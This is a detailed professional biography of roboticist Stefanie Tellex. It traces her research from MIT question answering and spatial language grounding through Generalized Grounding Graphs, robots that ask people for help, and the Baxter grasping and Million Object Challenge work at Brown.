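# Stefanie Tellex: A Professional Biography

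## Student years at MIT: from answering questions to language about space

Stefanie Tellex is a computer science professor at Brown University who works on robots that understand human language. She trained at MIT and has led Brown's Humans to Robots Lab since joining the faculty in 2013. In *Stefanie Tellex*, a Brown University profile from the time of her appointment, she described her aim as making robots that untrained users "can just talk to" as they would to another person.

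Most of Tellex's work concerns grounding, which means connecting words to the things, places and actions they refer to. A program can do a surprising amount without it. If "Lincoln", "shot" and "John Wilkes Booth" often appear near each other in a body of text, a program can correctly answer "Who shot Lincoln?" by counting words, without representing a person or a shooting. That may be enough for a quiz, but a robot told to go to the kitchen has to move, so it must work out which part of its map is the kitchen and which movements count as going there.

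All four of Tellex's degrees are from MIT. The title page of her doctoral thesis, *Natural Language and Spatial Reasoning* (2010), lists an S.B. (MIT's bachelor's degree) in computer science from 2002, an M.Eng. in the same subject from 2003 and an M.S. in media arts and science from 2006. She received the Ph.D. in September 2010. Her second master's thesis, *Grounding Language in Spatial Routines* (2006), gives the same dates for the first two degrees, and Brown Computer Science's hiring announcement, *Stefanie Tellex Joins the Department as Assistant Professor*, also lists all four as MIT degrees. Some machine-made profiles wrongly say her degrees are from Brown.

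### Answering questions from text

Tellex's first research was in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Boris Katz, of what became MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), supervised her M.Eng. thesis, *Pauchok* (2003), on a modular framework for question answering. *Quantitative Evaluation of Passage Retrieval Algorithms for Question Answering*, which she wrote with Katz and colleagues the same year, tested one module of such systems on its own.

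Their example was "When did Hawaii become a state?" A typical system of the time first determined that the answer should be a date and turned the rest of the question into search terms. It then fetched documents containing those terms, including a story about the actor Tom Selleck and the cost of filming in Hawaii. A third step picked out paragraph-sized passages, and a fourth extracted an exact answer, 1959, from the best of them. They tested the third step, passage retrieval, which nobody had studied much.

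The experiment tested each of eight passage-retrieval algorithms with each of three sources of documents: Lucene, a keyword search engine; PRISE, which weights search terms statistically; and an "oracle" that returned only documents known to contain an answer. The group tuned the algorithms on questions from one year of the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation of retrieval systems, and tested them on the next year's. Every algorithm worked from the first 200 documents and returned passages of 1,000 bytes, so none could score higher by returning more text. The group measured the share of questions left unanswered and the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of a score that is 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on.

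With Lucene, the algorithms missed between 38.6% and 44.2% of questions under the more lenient scoring, and the differences in performance were not statistically significant. With PRISE, the differences were significant. The best algorithm missed 30.8%, while a baseline that only counted the question's words in each sentence missed 42.0%. Even with the oracle's documents, the best algorithm missed about 7%. The three strongest algorithms, from IBM, the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) and a system called SiteQ, were statistically indistinguishable, and all three gave higher scores when the question's words appeared close together.

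Tellex and colleagues pointed out that a system asked "What is the highest dam in the U.S.?" could return a report of flooding on the Chattahoochee River, which was near its crest at a dam and at "its highest level since 1929". The passage contains the question's important words, close together, but is unrelated to the question. The group proposed comparing grammatical relations as well as words. Tellex's publication list, MIT CSAIL's *Peer Reviewed Publications*, records that the paper won Best Student Paper at SIGIR 2003, a conference on information retrieval.

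### "Perception and action"

Tellex left question answering despite the prize. She told the journalist Matthew Hutson, in *Hi, robot*, that she had been fascinated by talking computers since the age of 10 or 12, when she typed in the code of ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist with formulaic replies. But working on question answering in college left her "really disillusioned". It came down to counting which words appeared together, and she felt that "something was fundamentally missing in terms of what language is."

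Deb Roy, who became her doctoral adviser at the MIT Media Lab, shared the complaint. By her account, he told her that "what's missing is perception and action," because language is about something and people learn what it is about by experience. She was recalling this years later and probably tidied it, but it fits her published work. Almost everything she published from 2006 on connects words to a space, a video or a robot.

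The first result was a simulated vehicle that took spoken commands. In *Spatial Routines for a Simulated Speech-Controlled Vehicle* (2006), Tellex and Roy defined each word in a small lexicon as a "spatial routine", a script built from basic operations on an occupancy grid (a map whose cells mark space as free or blocked). For a command such as "Go across the room", the system parsed the sentence, combined the scripts for its words according to the parse, and ran the combined script to select a goal. The path therefore depended on the surroundings. In an empty room with a doorway to its left, the vehicle would go through the doorway; in a hallway approaching an intersection, it would go forward and then left. In her master's thesis that year, Tellex tested the approach as a language interface to a real-time strategy game.

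### Learning what "across" means

Writing a script for each word puts the burden on the programmer. By 2009, in *Grounding Spatial Prepositions for Video Search*, Tellex and Roy had moved to classifiers trained on examples. Tellex's doctoral thesis extended that method to whole sentences and applied it to video search, with the sample query "People walking through the kitchen and then going to the dining room", and to following route instructions, such as "Go down the hall towards the fireplace in the living room."

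Prepositions come first. For a path $t$ and an object $o$, Tellex estimated $p(r \mid t, o)$, the probability that a spatial relation $r$ such as "to" or "across" correctly describes the path relative to the object. The program reduces the scene to a few geometric measurements $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and combines them with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the measurements as independent once the relation is fixed:

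$$p(r \mid t, o) = \frac{p(r)\prod_i p(x_i \mid r)}{\sum_k p(r_k)\prod_i p(x_i \mid r_k)}$$

Choosing the measurements took the most thought. For "to", the net distance traveled toward the object worked better than the more obvious measurement, the distance between the end of the path and the object, because a person who moves around beside the sink the whole time also ends up near it. In one pair of scenes, the trained model gave "to the sink" a probability of 0.99 for one path and 0.10 for the other.

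"Across" was harder. Linguists had defined it as movement perpendicular to an object's main axis, but a square room has no single main axis, and there are many ways across it. Tellex used the path to define the axis. The program draws a line through the path's first and last points and extends it to the room's boundary, then measures how much of that line the path covers and how well the line divides the room. Because a snail can cross a leaf and a spaceship can cross the solar system, the program also divides all distances by the size of the scene or of something in it.

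To move from prepositions to sentences, Tellex and Thomas Kollar, a doctoral student at CSAIL, developed the spatial description clause. It has four slots: a figure (who or what moves), a verb, a spatial relation and a landmark. The hallway instruction breaks into "go / down / the hall" and "towards / the fireplace in the living room", with an unspoken "you" as the figure. A statistical labeler trained on hand-marked directions splits instructions into these clauses. It reproduced 60% of the hand-marked clauses exactly, and a second human annotator also agreed with Tellex on 60%.

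The model scores each slot separately and multiplies the results. With $f$, $v$ and $l$ for figure, verb and landmark:

$$p(f, v, r, l, t, o) = p(f \mid t,o)\,p(v \mid t,o)\,p(r \mid t,o)\,p(l \mid t,o)\,p(t,o)$$

Since "the door" could refer to any of several doors, the system adds up this quantity over all the candidate objects. It then multiplies across clauses and looks for the path with the highest result. Because each clause is split into slots, the system has to learn "down" only once, whatever verb or landmark comes with it, so a modest amount of training data covers a large number of sentences. However, the clauses cannot represent negation ("Do not go through the glass and wooden doors") or a choice between left and right.

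When people mentioned landmarks that were not on any map, the system used tags from more than a million photographs on the website Flickr. Cribs and changing tables often appear in photographs with babies, so the system could use them to identify "the baby's bedroom" without a label.

### Searching video of a home

The video came from the Human Speechome Project, in which Roy's group recorded a child's home with eleven ceiling cameras to study how the child learned to speak. Fourteen annotators watched clips of 2.5 to 40 seconds with one moving person marked, and described the motion in their own words so that somebody else could draw it on a floor plan. For each of the 696 descriptions, the system ranked the clip the annotator had seen along with nine others picked at random.

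Tellex, Kollar and colleagues reported in *Grounding Spatial Language for Video Search* (2010) that the system put the right clip in the top two for 58.3% of the descriptions, compared with 20% by chance. The thesis has a more useful comparison, in which the figure fell to 39.9% when the system used landmarks alone, without a model of spatial relations. Modeling the prepositions therefore substantially improved the results. The test somewhat understates the system's performance, because many clips showed people walking down the hallway, and a random clip that fitted the description equally well counted as an error if it ranked higher.

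Tellex, who built the system, also ran a small test in which she chose seven queries, ran them against fifty tracks and judged the matches herself. The mean average precision was 0.858, where 1 means that every relevant clip ranked above every irrelevant one. The score was perfect for "People walking into the kitchen" and lowest, at 0.583, for the longest query, about people going from the hallway door around the island to the sink.

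The paper won Best Student Paper at ICMI 2010, a conference on multimodal interfaces. The award appears in her publication list and on the *Understanding Natural Language Commands* page of Robust Robotics, Nicholas Roy's research group at CSAIL.

### Following directions

Nicholas Roy and Kollar also worked with her on the robot half of the thesis. *Toward Understanding Natural Language Directions* (Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, 2010) lists Tellex at the Media Lab and Kollar and Roy at CSAIL, with Kollar and Tellex as equal contributors. The paper came out in March 2010 and she defended her thesis on July 22 (MIT Media Lab, *Stefanie Tellex Thesis Defense*, 2010), so her work with CSAIL's roboticists was well under way before she finished her doctorate.

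Fifteen people each wrote directions between ten pairs of places on one floor of two adjoining MIT buildings, 150 sets in all, as if for a friend. Nobody told them that the directions were for robotics research. When other people tried to follow the directions, they succeeded 85% of the time, with rates ranging from 30% for the worst writer's directions to 100% for the best writer's.

The program was tested on a map of the floor that a robot had recorded beforehand with a laser scanner and a camera; no robot drove the routes during the test. The program searched the map for a path, matching each clause to a step between two viewpoints and scoring the step on its landmark, spatial relation and verb. The verb model had only "left", "right" and "straight", and scored a step by how closely its total turn matched the expected turn. With the whole map available, the program could search for the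 best complete route ("global" search). Without it, the program committed to a step after looking two clauses ahead ("local" search), which is closer to what a robot in an unfamiliar building has to do.

Kollar and colleagues gave the headline result as 60% of directions followed to within 15 meters of the destination. At 10 meters the results were:

| Method | Most probable path | Best of four paths |
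|---|---|---|
| Global search, with spatial relations | 48.0% | 59.3% |
| Global search, without them | 48.0% | 54.7% |
| Local search, with spatial relations | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Local search, without them | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Earlier landmark-only system | 34.0% | 34.0% |

The two columns differ because the writers' starting orientation was hard to recover from the data. The program tried all four compass directions, and the right-hand column counts whichever path ended closest to the true destination. This measure is generous because a robot would not know which path to pick. In the left-hand column, the system still clearly beat its predecessor but fell further short of the 85% that people achieved, and spatial relations made no difference to global search.

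Spatial relations such as "through" helped most in local search. A program with the whole map can find the right door because the later landmarks lie beyond it, but a program with no information past the door has to rely on the meaning of "through the door." To the group's surprise, the crude three-way verb model produced the largest gain over the earlier system. Many failures came from landmarks that the program could not resolve, such as places where the carpet changed color.

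In the last technical chapter of the thesis, also joint work with Kollar, Tellex went beyond left, right and straight to model verbs whose meaning depends on how two moving parties behave over time. The program checks at each moment whether the robot and the person are moving, close together, visible or approaching, and it replans at every step as the person moves. A researcher judged the robot's behavior correct for 90% of "go" commands, 80% of "follow", 78% of "avoid" and 70% of "meet", but only 29% of "bring". Bringing someone somewhere requires first reaching the person and then leading them, and neither the simple classifier nor the short planning horizon could handle these two stages. Tellex's examples of commands for future work included "Pick up the box and load it into the truck", and one of the machines she had in mind was CSAIL's robotic forklift. She worked on the forklift as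 a postdoctoral researcher, using a new model called Generalized Grounding Graphs.

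## Postdoctoral work at CSAIL: robots that follow commands and ask for help

After her doctorate, Tellex moved from the Media Lab to CSAIL as a postdoctoral associate. She later became a research scientist there, the post she held when Brown hired her for the fall of 2013. As a postdoc, she was technical lead of the Interpretation of Spatial Language project, which produced what Brown Computer Science described as "a language understanding system for robotic mobile manipulators", robots that drive around and handle objects.

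The lab's hardware attracted her. In an interview with the AI Institute, a robotics research organization where she later worked, she recalled that the lab she joined with Nicholas Roy and Seth Teller had "really robust robots like robotic forklifts and robotic wheelchairs", and that very few roboticists were thinking about language. She said she wrote some of the first papers on teaching robots language with statistical learning. That seems fair if "some" is taken literally, since her own 2011 paper cites several other groups that had trained programs to follow route directions in 2009 and 2010.

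The forklift could take spoken commands before Tellex worked on it. In 2010, Teller and fourteen colleagues, not including Tellex, described it as a voice-commandable machine for working alongside people outdoors. Tellex worked on letting people phrase commands in their own way, and she co-wrote the longer account published in 2014 with Matthew Walter, Teller and others. Her MIT CSAIL publication list also includes a 2010 paper on commanding a micro-air vehicle, a small flying robot, in ordinary language, to which she, Albert Huang, Abraham Bachrach and Thomas Kollar contributed equally.

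### Generalized Grounding Graphs

The model in Tellex's thesis turned every instruction into a sequence of clauses, each with the same four slots. That works for route directions but not for "Put the box on the pallet beside the truck." "Put" needs both a thing to move and a place to put it, and here the description of the place contains another phrase, "beside the truck." A program that treats "the pallet beside the truck" as a single block also cannot learn "beside" separately from "truck."

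In 2011, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues presented the replacement, Generalized Grounding Graphs (G3), in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*. G3 builds a new probabilistic model for each command, with a structure that follows the command's grammar. Tellex, Kollar and Steven Dickerson contributed equally to the paper. Kollar's MIT thesis under Nicholas Roy, *Learning to understand spatial language for robotic navigation and mobile manipulation*, addressed the same problem.

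The system first parses the command into a tree of phrases, each describing an event, an object, a place or a path. "Put the pallet on the truck" has four phrases: the whole command (an event), "the pallet" (an object), "on the truck" (a place) and, inside that, "the truck" (another object).

Every phrase $i$ then gets two variables. The first, $\gamma_i$, is its grounding, the thing in the world that the phrase refers to. For "the truck" this is an object on the robot's map, and for the whole command it is a sequence of robot actions. The second, $\phi_i$, is true if the grounding matches the phrase and false if it does not. With $\Gamma$ for all the groundings together and $\Phi$ for all the true-or-false variables, the robot looks for the groundings that make a complete match most probable:

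$$\arg\max_{\Gamma}\; p(\Phi = \text{True} \mid \text{command}, \Gamma)$$

This probability splits into one factor per phrase:

$$p(\Phi \mid \text{command}, \Gamma) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i \Psi_i(\phi_i, \lambda_i, \Gamma)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ stands for the phrase's own words, $\Psi_i$ is a positive score for how well they fit the groundings, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each factor uses only the groundings that its phrase involves. For the pallet command, numbering the phrases in the order above, the product is

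$$\Psi_1(\phi_1, \text{“put”}, \gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3)\;\Psi_2(\phi_2, \text{“the pallet”}, \gamma_2)\;\Psi_3(\phi_3, \text{“on”}, \gamma_3, \gamma_4)\;\Psi_4(\phi_4, \text{“the truck”}, \gamma_4)$$

The factor for "put" connects an action, a thing and a destination. In "Go to the pallet on the truck", "on the truck" identifies the pallet, so the parse is different and "on" connects two objects.

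The robot's task is to find the groundings, and the $\phi$ variables keep the arithmetic for this manageable. A probability distribution over groundings would have to add up to 1 across every possible plan, but each $\phi_i$ has only two possible values, so the system can normalize each factor separately.

Suppose the forklift faces a tire pallet, a truck and a trailer. Each number below is an invented probability that one word or phrase matches its grounding under a given plan.

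| Candidate plan | "put" | "the pallet" | "on" | "the truck" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the pallet on the truck | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Set the pallet on the trailer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Set the pallet on the ground by the truck | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Lift the pallet and stop there | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The robot picks the first plan. Each of the others fails on a different word, which is useful to know if the robot is going to ask about it. (The products do not have to add up to 1, because each one measures how well a single plan fits the command.)

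The factors themselves come from training data. Each has the form

$$\Psi_i = \exp\Big(\sum_k \mu_k\, s_k(\phi_i, \lambda_i, \Gamma)\Big)$$

where each $s_k$ is a yes-or-no feature and $\mu_k$ is its learned weight. A feature might be "the second object supports the first, and the phrase contains the word 'on'". The geometry alone would not be enough, because the program has to learn that support goes with "on" and not with "near". Tellex and colleagues therefore paired every geometric measurement with every word, after sorting continuous measurements such as distance into bins, and ended up with 147,274 features. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct true-or-false labels as probable as possible.

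The group made positive examples by marking by hand which object or place each phrase referred to, and negative examples by attaching random groundings to phrases. Some random groundings happened to fit, as when "the pallet" was matched with a different pallet, and the group had to relabel these as positive. To recognize unfamiliar nouns such as "wheel skid", the system used WordNet, a database of relations between words, and the Flickr photo tags from the earlier work on directions.

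Checking every combination of objects and actions would take too long, so the system first looks for objects and places, keeping at most twenty candidates for each phrase. It then searches the much larger space of action sequences, scoring each one against the verbs and paths in the command.

### How well the forklift understood

The training commands came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Forty-five people watched videos of a simulated forklift in a warehouse and typed a command that would make an expert human operator do the same thing. The 22 videos received an average of 13 commands each. Because the participants saw no text describing the scene, they used their own words, including "tyre", "tailor" for "trailer", and the confusing command "Load the forklift onto the trailer."

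On new scenarios, the trained model correctly classified whether a phrase matched a grounding 86% of the time. It did best on objects (91%) and worst on places (70%), where phrases like "just to the right of the furthest skid of tires" depend on point of view. Test error stopped falling after about 1,000 of the 3,000 annotated phrases, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

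In a harder test, the system planned a response to each test command, a simulator turned the plan into a video, and five people rated whether the forklift was carrying out the command. A video counted as correct if they agreed or strongly agreed. To check the raters, the group also showed them commands paired with the original videos, which they accepted 91% of the time, and with random videos, which they accepted 11%.

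| Condition | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Random scores, hand-marked phrases | 28% (±5) |
| Trained model, hand-marked phrases, 30 most confident commands | 63% (±8) |
| Trained model, automatic parsing, 30 most confident commands | 54% (±8) |
| Trained model, hand-marked phrases, all commands | 47% (±4) |

The training clearly helped. The fairest single figure is probably the 47%, because the 54% for the fully automatic system covers only the 30 commands it interpreted with the highest confidence. Tellex and colleagues gave no figure for automatic parsing on the whole test set, but it would presumably be below 47%. They also split commands with several parts into separate clauses for this evaluation, although they reported that the system could follow some longer ones, such as "Go to the first crate on the left and pick it up."

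They noted that the model could not represent negation, conditionals, quantifiers, abstract objects such as "the row of pallets", or pronouns. In "Pick up the pallet and put it on the truck", the model could not link "it" to the pallet. They suggested handling "Don't pick up the pallet" by setting some of the $\phi$ variables to false during the search. Each of these extensions would enlarge the search, which was already a bottleneck.

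G3 also needed a lot of hand annotation. Tellex, Pratiksha Thaker, Joshua Joseph and Nicholas Roy worked on reducing this in *Learning Perceptually Grounded Word Meanings from Unaligned Parallel Data* (2013), where "unaligned" means that nobody has marked which phrase goes with which object.

Another requirement was a map that already contained the name, shape and location of each object. Tellex, Walter, Sachithra Hemachandra, Bianca Homberg and Teller developed a way for a person to supply the names by giving the robot a guided tour. Tellex told Brown University that the resulting model of the environment was more accurate than the one the robot could make from its sensors alone.

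*Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017), a later and longer account of the G3 framework, covers its use on a wheelchair and a micro-air vehicle as well as the forklift.

### Asking about the unclear phrase

The gap between 63% and 47% shows that the system did better on the commands it was confident about, so its confidence gave some indication of when it was likely to be wrong. Because G3 scores each phrase separately, the scores could also show which part of the command was the problem. A robot can use this information to ask a question before it picks up the wrong pallet.

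Tellex, Thaker, Robin Deits and colleagues first wrote this up in a CSAIL technical report in January 2012. *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012), presented at a conference in Sydney that July, describes a method for choosing which question to ask. The robot estimates how uncertain it is about how each phrase maps to the world, and asks about the phrase it is least certain of.

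The usual measure of uncertainty in information theory is entropy. If a phrase might refer to several objects $g$ with probabilities $p(g)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_g p(g)\log_2 p(g)$$

In another invented example, there are two pallets and the robot gives each a probability of 0.5, but it is 95% sure which vehicle is the truck. The entropy is 1 bit for "the pallet" and about 0.29 bits for "the truck", so the robot should ask which pallet the person means. If it only asked the person to repeat the command, it might get the same ambiguous sentence.

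The robot joins the original command, its question and the person's reply into one larger grounding graph and searches again, so it can use "the one on the left" to work out what "the pallet" meant without the person repeating the rest of the command. *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, the 2013 journal version, was an invited paper in the *Journal of Human-Robot Interaction*, with Deits and Tellex as equal lead authors.

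### Asking for help

Clarifying questions help when a robot hasn't understood a command, but robots often understand a command and still can't carry it out. "Robots fail all the time," Tellex told Brown University, and anyone who has watched a robotics demonstration has probably seen someone "sneak in and kick something" to get the robot going again. She thought the robot might ask a person for help instead.

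She worked on this with Ross Knepper, Adrian Li, Nicholas Roy and Daniela Rus. She had already published with Rus, a CSAIL roboticist, on a robot that followed recipes. Knepper and Rus had a team of small wheeled robots that used their arms to assemble IKEA furniture. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) gave these robots a way to word a request so that a person who had not been watching could act on it.

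The plan for building a LACK table had 48 steps and took about ten minutes without failures, but something failed roughly every two minutes. A motion-capture system tracked every part, robot and person. Before and after each step, the software compared the tracked state with the state the plan required. If, for example, a robot wasn't holding a table leg when it should have been, the software stopped the assembly and looked up a human action that would fix the problem.

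The software then had to put that action into words. It generated candidate sentences from a small grammar, with verbs such as "give" and "flip" and prepositions such as "near" and "under", and used G3 to choose among them. The group called the method inverse semantics because G3 is normally used to find the meaning of a given sentence, and here it was used to find a sentence for a given meaning.

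The simpler version of the method, S1, picks the sentence that best fits the desired action. Each extra phrase multiplies a sentence's score by a factor of at most 1, so adding detail never raises the score. S1 therefore generates "Give me the white leg" even when there are several white legs.

The better version, S2, scores a sentence by the probability that a listener would arrive at the right action:

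$$h(\Lambda) = \frac{\sum_{\Gamma:\,\gamma_a = \gamma_a^*} p(\Phi \mid \Gamma, \Lambda, M)}{\sum_{\Gamma'} p(\Phi \mid \Gamma', \Lambda, M)}$$

$\Lambda$ is the sentence, $M$ is the robot's model of its surroundings, $\gamma_a$ is the action the listener understands, and $\gamma_a^*$ is the action the robot needs. All the $\phi$ variables in $\Phi$ are true. The numerator sums over the interpretations in which the listener understands the right action, and the denominator sums over all interpretations. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if all groundings are equally likely before the match between words and things is taken into account.

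Suppose the robot needs a white leg that is on a black table, and another white leg is on the floor. With invented numbers, "Give me the white leg" might fit either leg with probability 0.9. Its S1 score is then 0.9, but its S2 score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.5. Adding "that is on the black table" might lower the fit to 0.81 for the right leg and 0.09 for the wrong one. The short sentence then scores higher on S1, but the long one scores higher on S2, with 0.81/(0.81 + 0.09), or 0.9. Because computing the denominator requires a full round of language understanding for every candidate sentence, the software first made a shortlist with S1 and rescored only those sentences with S2.

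The group trained the model on 326 requests that Mechanical Turk workers had written for 21 videos of people assembling furniture. In an online test, other workers saw a picture of a scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the requested action. The test used four scenes with five actions each.

| Request | Correct choice |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% |
| "Help me" | 21.0% |
| Template ("Please hand me part 2") | 47.0% |
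| S1 | 52.3% |
| S2 | 64.3% |
| Written by hand | 94.0% |

S2's improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.002$), but S1's lead over the templates was not, so the benefit came from modeling the listener. People still misunderstood more than a third of S2's requests. Many took "near the black table" to mean "under the black table", and the grammar lacked the phrase "next to", which could have prevented the confusion.

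The group then ran a study with real robots and 16 participants. Each participant sat behind a whiteboard, working on a separate assembly task, and helped when a robot asked. The robots said only "Please help me" to eight participants and used S2 with the other eight. In fifteen-minute sessions, 57.1% of interventions were free of errors with the plain request, compared with 77.6% with S2 ($p = 0.039$). The S2 group also rated the robots as much better at communicating what they needed ($p = 0.001$).

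The other results were weaker. Average response time fell from 33.3 to 25.1 seconds, but the drop was not significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.092$). The average also excludes hand-offs of parts to the robot, which made up 50 of the 102 requests and which people found difficult even after practice. Eventual success, 70.3% against 80%, did not differ significantly either, probably because people had 60 seconds to keep trying different things. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* concludes that the method improved both speed and accuracy, but only the accuracy result was significant. "Please help me" was also an easy baseline to beat, and the study with real robots did not include the templates, which would have been a harder one.

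The robots were also far from autonomous, and experimenters had to intervene about once every six minutes. They stepped in 19 times to prevent hardware damage, 15 times to break an infinite loop in old software, and five times to restart crashed software. Some participants replied to a request with a question, which the robots could not answer. Tellex later returned to this kind of back-and-forth at Brown, in feedback experiments with a two-armed robot called Baxter.

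The idea dates from her time at CSAIL. She and Knepper were both there when they wrote a 2013 workshop paper on it, *Single Assembly Robot in Search of Human Partner*. The full paper appeared after she moved to Brown, and won Best Paper at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in Berkeley in July 2014. The Robotics Foundation's *best paper* list and her own publication list both date the award to 2014. Tellex (2014), a post on her lab's website titled *Best Paper at RSS 2015!*, has the wrong year in its title, since she posted it on December 25, 2014, months before the 2015 conference.

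## Founding and building the Humans to Robots Lab, 2013 to 2019

Tellex joined Brown as an assistant professor in 2013 and started the Humans to Robots Lab, whose motto is "empowering every person with a collaborative robot." In *5 Q's for Stefanie Tellex, Assistant Professor of Computer Science at Brown*, Joshua New asked her what the motto meant. She answered that robots can change the physical world in many ways, such as setting a table or making a bed, so a robot has to work out with the person which change they want.

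When Tellex arrived, Brown University presented communication as the main obstacle. According to its profile of her, robots could already do almost anything physically, but only roboticists could operate them. By 2015 she was much less optimistic about robots' physical abilities. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, she showed a photograph of a crowded pantry and said that "most robots can't pick up most objects most of the time." The team that had just won Amazon's contest for picking goods off shelves had used a vacuum cleaner instead of a gripper, and the contest shelves were much emptier than the pantry.

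In the lecture, she named three problems for robots: acting reliably in real surroundings, planning among hundreds or thousands of objects, and working out what people want. Her earlier research was mostly about the third, but a robot that understands "hand me the knife" also has to hold the knife without dropping it. She had seen the first problem firsthand with the furniture robots at MIT.

### A robot that practices

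To pick up an object, a robot needs to know what it is, where it is and where to put the gripper. In one approach, the robot infers all three for an object it has never encountered. Tellex recalled success rates of 70% or 80% for a leading system of this kind and expected lower rates in a real home. The other approach gives the robot a model of each object, which makes grasping much more accurate, but somebody has to build the models.

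Tellex and her doctoral student John Oberlin chose the second approach and had the robot build its own models. She told Providence Business News' *Five Questions With* that she had initially wanted a robot that could pick up about ten objects. Most labs adapt their software to each object by hand. Her group realized that if the robot could adapt the software itself, anyone could give it a new object to pick up.

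The robot was Baxter, a two-armed machine made by Rethink Robotics. Baxter first moves an arm back and forth over the object while an infrared sensor measures depth, producing a point cloud (a set of points on the object's surface). A camera in the wrist then photographs the object from many angles, and standard computer-vision software uses the photos to build a detector for the object. The software uses the object's shape to pick a promising grasp. Baxter then closes its gripper, lifts the object and shakes it to test the grip.

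The shake exposes problems that the scan misses. The software chose to grasp a heavy, slippery ruler near one end, where the gripper fitted well, and the ruler fell out. A salt shaker's black handles would have been easy to hold, but they absorbed the infrared light and did not show up in the scan, so the software chose the transparent bulb, which was too wide for the gripper.

Baxter therefore practices, using a bandit algorithm to choose where to grasp next. The algorithm divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown success rates. Baxter gets up to 50 tries but can stop after three if all of them succeed. Tellex recalls that the ruler took perhaps 20. Baxter ended up holding it in the middle.

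In the first evaluation, practice raised the success rate from about 50% to 75%. Baxter picked up many objects at least eight times out of ten, but a heavy garlic press only once. The record of failures is also useful because it shows which objects the robot can't pick up reliably.

### The Million Object Challenge

Rethink had sold about 300 Baxters to research labs, where many of them sat idle at night and on weekends. Oberlin, Maria Meier, Tim Kraska and Tellex proposed running the lab's software, Ein, on all of them to collect data on a million objects. A lab could leave a pile of objects beside its robot in the evening and find them scanned the next morning. Other robots could then download the results instead of practicing from scratch. Wright (2015) reported in *Great Innovative Idea* that the proposal was one of the winners of a "Blue Sky" ideas competition at a robotics workshop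 in Rome in July 2015.

Tellex hoped that the data would eventually make the first approach to grasping work. Computer-vision data sets contained millions of images, but they usually showed only one view of each object and included no record of anyone handling it. The largest robotics collections covered a few hundred objects.

According to Wright's post, the job would take 15 days if every Baxter ran continuously. Tellex told Brown University (2015) that it would take about 11. Both estimates look optimistic. Eleven days would allow less than ten minutes per object even if each robot used both arms independently around the clock, but the Humans to Robots Lab said in a post that scanning one small electronics part took about 15 minutes, before any practice.

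The robots were also less alike than expected. When the group installed its software on a Baxter at MIT, it had to change the camera location, the calibration and other settings. On a visit to Rethink, the group could calibrate only three of four arms. In 2015, Tellex planned to scan 500 to 1,000 objects at Brown, MIT, Yale and Rethink before asking everyone else to join.

By early 2016, she and Oberlin had data on roughly 200 objects, including a rubber duck and a child's shoe, according to MIT Technology Review. The data for each object took up only five to ten megabytes, so it would have been easy to share. In February the lab released data collected with its own Baxters. Its *Initial Data from the Million Object Challenge* called this a "teaser data set".

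A separate project, RoboBrain, tested whether one kind of robot could use what another had learned. Ashutosh Saxena, then at Cornell, taught his PR2 robot to lift small cups and place them on a table. Tellex downloaded the information and used it to train Baxter, which has a different body, to do the same task in different surroundings. She called the result "a baby step", Polhemus (2015) reported in *Slashdot And MIT Technology Review Cover A Brown/Cornell Collaboration That Allows Robots*.

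The Million Object Challenge seems to have faded out well short of its goal. It was still an active plan in April 2017, when Polhemus (2017), in *Stefanie Tellex Wins A CAREER Award For Robots That Help People*, described high school students collecting the largest-ever data set of object instances. But the Humans to Robots Lab's publication list includes no later paper presenting such a data set, and its *Million Object Challenge* page still describes the project as in "early alpha testing".

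Oberlin told The Brown Daily Herald (2015) that lighting was the most difficult part of robot vision and that a reflective object could look different enough to need several models. In 2017 he and Tellex published a method that reduces the effect of reflections by combining many pictures taken as the robot moves its camera. With this method, Baxter picked a metal fork out of a sink filled with running water.

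### Turning sentences into goals

The lab's second line of work began with an explanation Tellex received while collecting forklift commands at MIT. One of the online workers, who drove a forklift for a living, described how to pick up a dime with one by lowering a fork onto the coin and reversing, which flips the coin up onto the fork. Tellex knew that her system could not follow these instructions, because it could choose only from large actions such as picking up a pallet. Adding small movements would have meant that planning how to "put the pallet on the truck" required far too much computation. People switch freely between large actions and small movements, so she wanted planning methods that could do the same.

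The first step was to translate commands into reward functions instead of actions, because a fixed sequence of actions may fail if the furniture has moved or the robot has wheels instead of legs. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a planner works out how to get a high score. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, including Tellex, trained a system to translate commands this way, using demonstrations of commands being carried out. They showed that the learned model worked in new surroundings and on a robot with different actions.

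The underlying framework is a Markov decision process, which describes the possible states of the world, the robot's actions and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The planner looks for a policy $\pi$, a choice of action for every state, that maximizes the expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The command supplies only $R$, so the rest can change without retraining the language model.

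Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*, dealt with the dime problem more directly. For a command $c$, their system picks a level of detail $l$ and a reward function $m$ together:

$$\hat{l}, \hat{m} = \arg\max_{l,m} \Pr(l,m \mid c)$$

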